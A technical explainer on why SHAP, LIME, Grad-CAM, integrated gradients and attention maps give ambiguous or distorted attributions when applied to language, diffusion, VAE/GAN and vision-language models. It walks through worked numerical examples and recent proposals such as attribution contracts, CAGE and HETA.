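# How SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and attention maps fail on generative and vision-language models

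## The five methods, the four model families and the assumptions in question

SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and attention maps are methods for explaining a machine-learning model's output in terms of parts of its input, such as words, pixels or patches of pixels. Each produces an attribution, a set of scores that divides the output among those parts. All five methods date from 2014 to 2017. Attention maps started in machine translation, while the other four were developed mainly for classifiers. Researchers now apply all five to models that write text, generate images and answer questions about pictures.

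The simplest case is an image classifier that takes one photograph $x$ and returns one number $f(x)$, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. The number an attribution explains is called its target score. Suppose a photograph has two patches, one with the ears and one with the whiskers. The cat score is 0.9 with both patches visible, 0.5 with only the ears, 0.3 with only the whiskers and 0.1 with both greyed out.

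### SHAP and LIME

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the features are the players and the target score is the payoff. A coalition $S$ is a subset of features left in place while the others are removed or replaced, and $v(S)$ is the model's score for that coalition. With $F$ as the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

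$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

This is the average amount that feature $i$ adds across every order in which the features could be added. The ears add 0.4 if they come first (0.5 − 0.1) and 0.6 if they come second (0.9 − 0.3), so their value is 0.5. The whiskers add 0.2 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, which is the difference between the model's outputs for the full photograph and the blank one.

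Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set $v(S)$ to the model's expected output given the features in $S$. Because that expectation is hard to compute, they approximate it by either sampling the missing features as if they were independent of the present ones or filling in their averages, which also assumes the model is linear. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The scores must sum to the model's output once a base value is included, a feature absent from the input must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every coalition. The scores are unique only for a given way of filling in missing features, so replacing part of an image with a grey patch can give different scores from replacing it with a blurred patch.

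With $M$ features there are $2^M$ coalitions. KernelSHAP recasts the problem as a regression, which in practice needs only a sample of them. It fits a linear model $g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z'_i$, where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if not, and it weights each coalition by

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

Here $|z'|$ is the number of features present. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the fit to match their scores exactly. With ten features, a coalition of one has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five has weight of about 0.0014, so nearly empty and nearly full inputs influence the fit most. In the cat example, the fit must match the scores 0.1 and 0.9, the other two coalitions have equal weight, and least squares again gives 0.5 and 0.3.

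LIME is a year older and uses a similar regression with a different weighting. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut an image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), grey out random selections of them, run the classifier on every masked copy and fit a simple model to the results:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

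In this formula, $z'$ records which patches are kept, $z$ is the resulting image, $D$ measures its distance from the original, $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ limits the number of patches in the explanation. If every greyed-out patch halves the weight, the four copies of the cat photograph have weights 1, ½, ½ and ¼. A linear fit with a constant term then gives the ears 0.53 and the whiskers 0.33. These sum to 0.87, whereas the score changed by 0.8. A narrower kernel moves these values towards 0.6 and 0.4, and a very wide one moves them towards 0.5 and 0.3. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights are chosen heuristically and that the result can break the first or the third of their properties.

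Ribeiro and colleagues noted two limits of LIME. A list of present and absent patches can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear fit. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually uses, which researchers usually test by intervening on the input. LIME was also already slow in 2016, taking about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network.

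### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

The other two classifier methods need access to the model's internals because they use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the target score changes when one number in the input or an inner layer changes slightly.

The gradient at the input itself can miss the point entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. It climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, though $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the score. Integrated gradients therefore collects gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, the reference input that stands for "nothing here", to the actual input:

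$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For the example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope, ½, by the distance travelled, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole rise. This illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral, and the paper recommends checking that the attributions add up to the difference and taking more steps if they do not.

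Shapley values have the same sum property as integrated gradients, but the two methods can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight path from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so integrated gradients gives it the full 1 and $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley calculation switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever feature is switched second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

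The straight line is also a choice. The 2017 paper argued that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that later work produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it characterises the method from other sets of axioms. Users lose little in practice, because completeness holds on any path. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) relies on this to vary the path. Of the axioms it lists, only the equal treatment of interchangeable variables may fail as a result.

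Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter yields a channel, a grid of activations that are high where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ positions of channel $A^k$ and then combine the channels with these averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Bigr).$$

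In a 2 × 2 example with two channels, the first channel has activations 2 and 1 in the top row and zeros below. Its four gradients are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so its weight is their mean, 0.5. The second channel has zeros on top and 1 and 3 below, with weight −0.2. The weighted sum is 1 and 0.5 in the top row and −0.2 and −0.6 in the bottom row. ReLU sets the negative cells to zero, so the map highlights the top of the image. On the VGG network, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, which the software enlarges to cover the photograph. Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, far less computation than masking patches one by one. It has no completeness property, so the cells of the map do not sum to the class score.

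Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to combine high-level content with spatial detail. The fully connected layers after it lose the spatial detail, and Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers were much worse at separating classes.

### Attention maps

A transformer is a network that processes tokens (words, pieces of words or patches of an image) and lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens. From every token the network computes a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, define the operation as

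$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax turns each row of match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If one query matches three keys with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A heat map shows these weights with one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it.

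*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) already plotted such matrices and interpreted them as a soft alignment between the two languages. To translate "the" in "the man", a system translating into French has to choose among "le", "la", "les" and "l'", and the weights for that word covered both "the" and "man". Vaswani and colleagues mentioned that their design could also make models more interpretable. But their base model has 18 attention layers across the encoder, the decoder and the links between them, with eight heads in each layer. One sentence pair therefore produces 144 matrices, and a single heat map can show only one of them or an average.

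### How the four model families produce an output

An autoregressive language model runs once for every token it produces, whereas a classifier runs once per input. At each step the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. That token is added to the generated prefix (the tokens produced so far), which becomes part of the input for predicting the next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product $\prod_t p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$. During training the data contains the correct continuation, so a causal mask sets the match scores for all later positions to minus infinity, and the softmax gives them a weight of zero.

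Diffusion models start from noise. In the standard recipe, which Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, sets out, training images pass through many steps of the form

$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal N\bigl(x_t;\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\,\beta_t I\bigr).$$

With $\beta_t=0.02$, a step keeps about 99 per cent of each pixel's value and adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The network learns to undo this. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and denoises it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. Each step is a separate run of the network on a different input. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed version of the image, then decode the result into pixels.

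The same idea works for text, with masks in place of noise. Generation begins with a row of mask tokens. At each denoising step, the network predicts all the masked positions at once. The sampler keeps some of the predictions, often the most confident ones, and leaves the other positions masked until a later step. Positions can therefore be filled in any order, so a word near the end of a sentence may be fixed before the first word.

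Variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs) form one family because both turn a random vector into an output in a single pass. Each coordinate of that vector is a latent variable. A VAE consists of an encoder, which compresses an example into a latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the example from that vector. Training improves the reconstruction and pulls the latent vectors towards a known distribution, usually a bell curve around zero. To generate a new example, the user draws a vector from that distribution and runs only the decoder.

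A basic GAN has no encoder. Its generator maps a random vector to an image, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator is trained to make that task harder. After training, only the generator is needed, and its input is the random vector, so there is no input photograph whose pixels an attribution method could score.

Vision-language models take images and text together and come in two designs. *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) lists CLIP as a model that takes an image and a text and outputs a similarity score. CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the text, and the score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. LLaVA takes the same two inputs but answers in text. An image encoder produces a sequence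 of visual tokens, and a language model processes them along with the question and generates the answer one token at a time, like any autoregressive model.

Most of these systems also draw random numbers while generating an output. The same prompt can therefore give a different output on the next run unless the user fixes the seed, the number that determines those draws.

### What the methods take for granted

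Researchers applied these methods to generative models early. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on image captioning and visual question answering in the paper that introduced the method. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to attribute each word of a German translation to words in the English sentence, and found "morgen" mostly attributed to "morning". They needed 100 to 1,000 steps to approximate the integral because the network was so non-linear. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapts LIME to language models and image editors by perturbing the words of the prompt, measuring how much the output changes and fitting a weighted linear model to those changes.

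The survey *Explainable Generative AI* (2026) reviewed 45 primary studies published up to April 2025, including 25 on transformers and 11 on GANs, and found that LIME and SHAP "remain the default choices". Several of its examples, however, explain classifiers rather than generators. One uses Grad-CAM on a detector that separates diffusion-made images from real ones, and another applies LIME and SHAP to a language model fine-tuned to detect harassment. Both still have one input and one class score, as in the methods' original setting. When the model being explained generates content, six assumptions come into question.

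SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients all assume there is a single scalar score to explain, though attention maps can be computed without one. A classifier supplies this score, but when a model generates text or an image, the analyst has to construct one, such as the log-probability of one token, and the attribution explains only that score.

SHAP and LIME also assume that features are removable, meaning that the model's response to an input with parts missing is informative about the intact input. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that some mixtures of input and baseline would be very different from anything in the training data and would lead to artefacts. A model's behaviour on such off-distribution inputs may be a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use. With features missing, a generator may produce a completely different output, whereas a classifier still returns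 a score for the same class.

The choice of baseline matters most for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because a picture of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can score zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from it would pick up traces of the microscope. For text, they replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) with zeros. They concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In a VAE with the usual bell-curve distribution, the all-zero latent vector is the centre of that distribution. The decoder turns it into a picture as it does any other vector, so it does not represent an absence of signal.

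Grad-CAM needs a feature map in which each grid cell corresponds to a place in the image. The channels also have to carry evidence for the score being explained, so that one averaged gradient fairly summarizes each channel's effect on that score. The last convolutional layer of a classifier comes close to meeting both conditions, but a transformer mixes information between positions in every layer, and a diffusion model has a new set of feature maps at each denoising step.

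Reading an attention map as an explanation assumes that attention weight measures influence. This is doubtful because the formula multiplies each weight by a value, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little. If the three tokens with weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have values 0.1, 2 and 0.5, they contribute about 0.07, 0.49 and 0.05 to the output. The token with the brightest cell on the map then supplies about a ninth of the total. Information may also reach the output by routes other than attention. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point about recurrent translation models, in which a word can also affect the output through the network's running memory.

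The last assumption is that contributions add up. In the cat photograph, the ears were worth 0.4 alone and 0.6 next to the whiskers. The extra 0.2 comes from the two patches together, and the Shapley formula splits it equally between them, so the final scores of 0.5 and 0.3 don't show that the patches interacted. This loss is tolerable with two small patches, but it matters more when a vision-language model gets a photograph of a red car and the question "What colour is the car?" Neither the image nor the question alone would produce the answer "red". Nearly all of the effect is a cross-modal interaction, which depends on image and text together and cannot be written as an image part plus a text part.

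## What counts as the output and what counts as the input

A language model makes a separate prediction for every token, so anyone explaining "the output" has to decide which predictions to explain or how to combine them, and whether to count the model's own earlier words as causes. Diffusion models add a series of intermediate states, any of which could be the target of the explanation. An image generator's final output is a grid of pixels, with no score for the picture as a whole.

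### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning, because they depend on choices that analysts often leave unstated. An Attribution Contract is a statement of those choices. It has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- Score: the number that the attribution divides up, such as a token's log-probability or its logit (the raw value that the softmax converts into a probability).
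- Conditioning: what the analyst holds fixed. A fixed token stays in the model's input at its real value but can't receive attribution. In integrated gradients, it keeps that value along the whole path instead of starting from the baseline.
- Output: the thing to explain, such as the next token, a span of text or an intermediate diffusion state.
- Process: how the model generates, for example from left to right or by repeated denoising.
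- Eligible features: the parts that may receive attribution.

Nguyen's example is a model that receives the prompt "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and generates "Le chien est noir." Suppose the analyst applies integrated gradients to "noir". If attribution can go to both the prompt and the French words already generated, most of it goes to "Le chien est". If the analyst holds those French words fixed and attributes only to the prompt, most of it goes to "black". Both maps are correct, but the first shows which parts of the context helped the model predict "noir", while the second shows which prompt words mattered given the French already written. The analyst could also explain the whole sentence by summing its tokens' log-probabilities and attributing the sum to the prompt.

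The table lists these three contracts and three more for diffusion language models. The prompt is $x$, the generated text is $y$, and a partly finished state is $z_t$. Diffusion steps count down, so $z_{>t}$ is the set of states that came before $z_t$.

| Contract | Score | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | $\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ | nothing | prompt and generated prefix |
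| Prompt-conditioned | $\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ | generated prefix | prompt |
| Span-level | $\log p(y_{1:T}\mid x)$ | generated span | prompt |
| State-level (diffusion) | $\log p(z_t\mid x,z_{>t})$ | nothing | prompt and earlier states |
| Denoising-stage (diffusion) | change in $\log p(y\mid x)$ when one stage changes | nothing | denoising stages |
| Prompt-to-output (diffusion) | $\log p(y\mid x)$ | nothing | prompt |

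If a diffusion model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the last three rows correspond to different questions: what shaped a particular half-masked version of the answer, which stage fixed the answer as Paris rather than another capital, and which prompt words account for "Paris" in the final output.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Confusing two definitions of the input can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose a model summarizes a document and includes a fact that the document does not contain. An analyst attributes the false token to both the document and the part of the summary already written. The preceding words of the summary get most of the attribution, so the analyst concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating attribution to the model's own generated tokens as an explanation of the prompt's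 role. To find out which part of the document contributed, the analyst has to hold the unfinished summary fixed and attribute the false token to the document alone. The first analysis suggests changing how the model decodes text, while the second suggests changing a passage in the source.

Nguyen measured how much attribution could be misread this way in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model answered 120 questions from the Natural Questions Open dataset in at most 16 tokens each, and Nguyen used integrated gradients to attribute each generated token's logit to all the tokens before it. On average, the tokens already generated received 29 per cent of the attribution (measured in absolute value), the question 25 per cent and the system prompt 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to template tokens, which mark where each turn of the conversation begins and ends. Much of that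 went to the first token in the text, an attention sink, which receives a large share of attention whatever the content.

Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and attributed the same logits to the prompt alone. This removed the prefix from the map and also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would mean the same order), and on average they shared just over half of their top five tokens. The order can change because the prefix now has its real value at every point on the path, so the gradients for the prompt tokens come from different inputs.

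### Logit, log-probability or probability

After settling on the token and the eligible features, the analyst must still choose whether to explain the token's logit, probability or log probability. This choice can change which features appear important. Suppose a model chooses between "noir" and "blanc", and both logits are 0 at the baseline. One prompt word adds 2 to both logits, and a second adds 1 to "noir" only. The logit of "noir" rises by 3, of which the first word contributes 2. But adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the rise in the probability of "noir" from 0.5 to 0.73 is entirely due to the second word.

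On OLMoE, Nguyen found that prompt-token rankings for the logit had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those for the log-probability and 0.62 with those for the probability. The correlation between the log-probability and probability rankings was the lowest, at 0.47, although these two quantities always put candidate output tokens in the same order. The gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability. At a single input, this factor is the same for every feature, so it can't alter the ranking. Along the path of integrated gradients it varies, so the probability version gives more weight to points where the model assigns the token a higher probability.

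These figures come from one attribution method and short answers. Integrated gradients also misses completeness by a wide margin on this model, because the choice of sub-networks can change along the path. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. The attributions still carry information, since their ranking did better than random orderings in most of Nguyen's deletion tests.

### "An LLM is just a classifier"

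Some practitioners, such as Christoph Molnar, see less of a problem here. In the newsletter post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, he argues that a large language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. His example is the eight-token prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", for which the model's most likely next token is "No", with a probability of about 36 per cent. An analyst can use that token's log-probability as the target score and compute a Shapley value for each prompt token. To explain a longer answer, the analyst appends "No" to the input, explains the next token, and so on. A six-token answer gives a table of 8 × 6 = 48 scores.

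This reply is right about a single step, because once the analyst has chosen a token, there is a definite number to explain and the classical definitions apply unchanged. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, agree but argue that explaining a whole answer takes more than a series of such steps. Molnar's procedure leaves "No" intact when explaining the tokens that follow, so it uses the prompt-conditioned contract. If a prompt word helped to produce "No", and "No" then shaped the rest of the answer, the later columns of the table omit that indirect influence.

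### Influence through earlier tokens

Walker and Ewetz found this omission in most attribution methods for generated text. The usual procedure scores the prompt separately for each generated token, discards the scores of earlier generated tokens and adds up the rest. Their alternative, CAGE, keeps the discarded scores and traces influence back through them. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the remaining scores for each generated token so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with $A_{ij}$ the direct influence of token $j$ on token $i$, the total influence along all routes is

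$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose 0.9 of the first generated token's attribution goes to prompt word P and 0.1 to prompt word Q. For the second token, 0.1 goes to P, 0.2 to Q and 0.7 to the first generated token. Q has twice as much direct influence as P on the second token. Including indirect influence through the first token raises P's share to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and Q's to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

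Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, scoring sentences rather than tokens. In one test, the models solved arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, and a coverage measure counted how many of the relevant sentences received roughly an equal share of the attribution. CAGE raised coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average. The gains were large for a method that deletes sentences (from 0.26 to 0.44 on Llama 3 8B) and small or absent for integrated gradients (from 0.16 to 0.15 on the same model). The measure assumes that the model relies about equally on every relevant sentence, which may be false. The deletion tests don't depend on that assumption, and CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, though often by a small margin. One drawback of CAGE is that it sets negative scores to zero,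 which hides any word that made the answer less likely. Another is that it assumes influence passes from token to token in fixed proportions.

A second proposal keeps the single-token target and changes the way of measuring influence on it. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that gradients miss a token when the score is flat at the current input but would change after a larger edit. They also argue that attention weights miss influence that travels through several layers by other routes. Nguyen describes HETA as a criticism about effects across generation steps, but the argument concerns how the model computes one prediction. HETA's score for input token $i$ is

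$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ follows attention through the layers to the target position and accounts for the size of the value vectors. $S_i$ uses second derivatives (the Hessian matrix) to estimate curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. $I_i$ measures how much the predicted distribution changes when token $i$ is masked.

The paper illustrates the flat-gradient problem with the function $\log(1+e^z)$ at very negative $z$. At $z=-10$ the slope is about 0.000045, yet raising $z$ to 5 increases the function from almost 0 to about 5. The second derivative at $z=-10$ is also about 0.000045, so it would not reveal this increase either. The masking term could reveal it, because masking changes the input by a large amount.

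Pramanik and colleagues report large gains for their method, HETA, over existing methods. For one measure, they perturb the input according to the attribution scores and record how far the output distribution shifts. On a test of long-range word associations with Llama 3.1 70B, HETA scored 9.9 on this measure, ReAGent 1.55 and integrated gradients 0.13. ReAGent replaces input words with another model's suggestions. The researchers also built 2,000 paragraphs that join a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They scored each method by subtracting its attribution on the story from its attribution on the science passage. With GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80, ReAGent 3.60 and integrated gradients −0.34.

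The second set of results is hard to interpret. The stated procedure makes the attributions in a paragraph sum to 1, so a difference of 4.80 should be impossible. GPT-4o and GPT-5 labeled the relevant words, although the paper calls these labels human annotations in places. The test covers only attributions for the first token of each answer, before the model has generated any others, so it can't show whether HETA captures influence passed on through earlier generated tokens. HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods, particularly on long texts.

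### An unfinished state as the target

In a diffusion language model, the target can be the partly generated text. In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) add up the log-probabilities that the model assigns at a given denoising step to the tokens it has already filled in, then apply integrated gradients to the activations of a chosen layer. The baseline masks the prompt but keeps the generated tokens, so the result includes the prompt's effect at that step but not its earlier effect on those tokens.

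This target doesn't exist at every step. DiffuGPT-M, the model Aswal and Hudelot studied, generates text in 64 steps. On a task about word meanings, the prompt received no attribution at 22.3 per cent of steps, mostly early ones, before the model had filled in an answer. The alternative is to fix a target text in advance and score it at every step, including steps at which the model has not committed to it. For questions with two possible answers, Aswal and Hudelot scored both and subtracted one score from the other, so the attribution explains why the model favoured one answer over the other rather than why it supported a single answer. When the model answered correctly, positive attribution was concentrated on the facts that lead to the correct answer, but less so as denoising went on.

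### Inventing a score for whole texts and images

A log-probability requires access to the model's internals or an interface that reports it. When Molnar wrote, GPT-5 and Claude did not provide log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compare ways of turning a text into a number, which they call scalarizers. If log-probabilities are available, the analyst can perturb the input to $x$ and rescore the original answer $y^o$, which has $\ell$ tokens:

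$$S(x)=\frac1\ell\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y^o_t\mid y^o_{<t},x).$$

Without log-probabilities, the model has to write a new answer for each perturbed input, and the score is the similarity between the new answer and the original. This can be measured by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts, or by BERTScore, which matches their words by embedding. In the paper's tests, log-probability gave clearly different rankings from the similarity scores. It also gave the explanations that held up best when evaluated with a different scalarizer, and BERTScore came closest to it among the text-only options. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, significantly more judged the BERTScore explanations to be faithful. The survey measured what people perceived, which need not match what the model used.

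Similarity scores can also stay high when the important part of an answer changes. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) masks objects in a photograph and scores each new answer by how similar its embedding is to that of the original answer. If hiding an object changes "The car is red" to "The car is blue", the two sentences may have similar embeddings even though the answer is now wrong.

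The analyst has even more to decide with an image generator. Dehghani scores each altered prompt by the Wasserstein distance (how much one distribution must be rearranged to match another) between the new image and the original. This score shows which words change the image most, but because a distance has no direction, it doesn't show whether a word made the person in the image look older or younger.

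Classifying the generated images can show which way a word pushes them. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, asked which word in "a respected doctor at the hospital" led Stable Diffusion to draw mostly men. They replaced one word at a time with alternatives from a language model, generated new images and used CLIP to label each person as male or female. The share labelled female was 0.160 with the original prompt, 0.533 when they replaced "doctor" and 0 when they replaced "hospital". "Doctor" therefore pushed the images towards men and "hospital" slightly towards women. These scores explain a proportion over many images, not any single picture, and they depend on CLIP's labels. For "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", every image showed a man whichever single word they replaced, so every word scored zero. Some words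 got a non-zero score only when they replaced two words at once.

The score can also come from one part of the picture. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) gave the image generator SDXL a prompt that placed a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right. It replaced the embedding of one prompt word with padding and measured how the denoising network's prediction changed across the image, averaged over ten seeds. Adding up the change on the left side would give a score for the region with the dog. The paper measured the change at low, medium and high noise, so the analyst has to choose a denoising step as well as a region. The score explains the network's prediction at that step, whereas Dehghani's and Lin's scores come from finished images.

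## SHAP and LIME on autoregressive models

To explain a generated answer with SHAP or LIME, an analyst divides the prompt into units, removes some of them, runs the model and scores the result. After many repetitions, a regression gives each unit a weight. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a short text about Beyoncé. The first sentence lists her professions, and the second begins "Born and raised in Houston". Asked where she was born, the model answers, "She was born and raised in Houston."

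Suppose the analyst keeps the first sentence as one unit and cuts the second into phrases. With only the first sentence left, the model outputs that the answer is not in the context, which has a similarity of 0.01 to the original answer. Restoring "Born and raised in Houston" brings back the original answer, with a similarity of 1. If the analyst then drops "and raised", the model generates "She was born in Houston", and the similarity is 0.4.

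These three scores are already distorted. Dropping "and raised" lowers the score by 0.6, even though both answers give the same birthplace. The phrase gets credit for the answer's wording, although the user only asked for a fact.

### Removing and replacing words

Small units give a detailed explanation but produce broken prompts. LIME's usual sampler removes a random number of units, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, so the average copy of a 20-word prompt lacks ten or eleven words. Much lighter edits can make a sentence ungrammatical. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) altered sentences with three simple operations, one of which deleted between one and five tokens. A language model checked 5,000 of the results and classified 93.72 per cent as ungrammatical. That figure covers all three operations, so the share for deletion alone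 may differ.

*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) explains why this problem is worse for text than for images. Even a small change to a sentence can produce an off-distribution input, whereas a photograph with a masked patch is usually still coherent. A chatbot that receives half a question may also ask what the user meant instead of answering. The score then drops whenever removing a word makes the question unclear, even if that word had little to do with the content of the answer.

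Removing whole sentences avoids most of the broken grammar. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a version of LIME that deletes random sets of sentences and joins the rest into a new prompt. But a remaining sentence may depend on a deleted one. If the analyst deletes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the model can no longer identify "She" in the next sentence, "She moved to Paris".

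Another option is to replace words instead of deleting them. In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Molnar gives the example of swapping one place name for others. This keeps the sentence plausible, but the score for "Palm Coast" then measures how much the answer depends on this town rather than another, not how much it depends on the prompt naming a town at all. If every substitute leads to the same answer, the name scores zero even when the model needed some place name to answer.

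*LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text and reports a ROC-AUC 34 to 135 per cent higher than ordinary LIME's. A perfect ranking scores 1 on this measure and a random one scores 0.5, so where the gain was 135 per cent, ordinary LIME must have scored 0.43 or less, which is worse than chance. The experiments tested explanations of classifiers, and a replacement that barely affects a sentiment label could still substantially change a generated answer.

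### Phrases and repeated facts

Even with grammatical prompts, the choice of units affects how much credit each word gets. The name "Krusty Krab" takes four tokens in Molnar's example prompt. Suppose the full name raises the target score by 0.8 and has no effect if any of the four tokens is missing. The Shapley formula gives each token 0.2, so all four rank below another word credited with 0.3. If the name were treated as a single unit, it would get 0.8 and rank first.

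Repetition causes a different problem. Suppose two sentences in a document both state the birthplace, and either is enough for the model to answer correctly. Removing only one doesn't change the answer, so a method that removes one unit at a time gives both a score of zero. The Shapley value of each is ½, because it averages over every order in which the sentences could be added, and a sentence contributes 1 when added before the other and 0 when added after.

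LIME's result depends on the width of its kernel. If each removed sentence halves a copy's weight, the fit gives each of the two sentences a coefficient of ⅓. If each removal cuts the weight to a tenth, the coefficients are only 0.09, because the copy that lacks both sentences has very little weight. The sentence-level version of LIME adds a Lasso penalty, which pushes small coefficients to zero, so both sentences could disappear from the explanation.

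Neighbouring words often carry overlapping information, which can make their order in an importance ranking unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared token rankings across five fine-tuned copies of a model and found that 14.5 per cent of adjacent pairs changed order often. The rankings came from attention weights, not SHAP or LIME, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary.

### Rescoring and regenerating

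For each altered prompt, the analyst can either rescore the original answer or have the model generate a new one. To rescore, a transformer can process all the answer's tokens in one forward pass, because they are already known. With 1,000 altered prompts and 100-token answers, rescoring takes 1,000 forward passes, while regenerating takes 100,000 decoding steps.

The difference in running time is smaller than 100 to 1, because a decoding step processes only one new token and reuses stored results for the earlier ones. But the steps within an answer have to run in sequence, while rescoring handles the whole answer in parallel. (For a diffusion model, each regenerated output requires a full series of denoising steps.)

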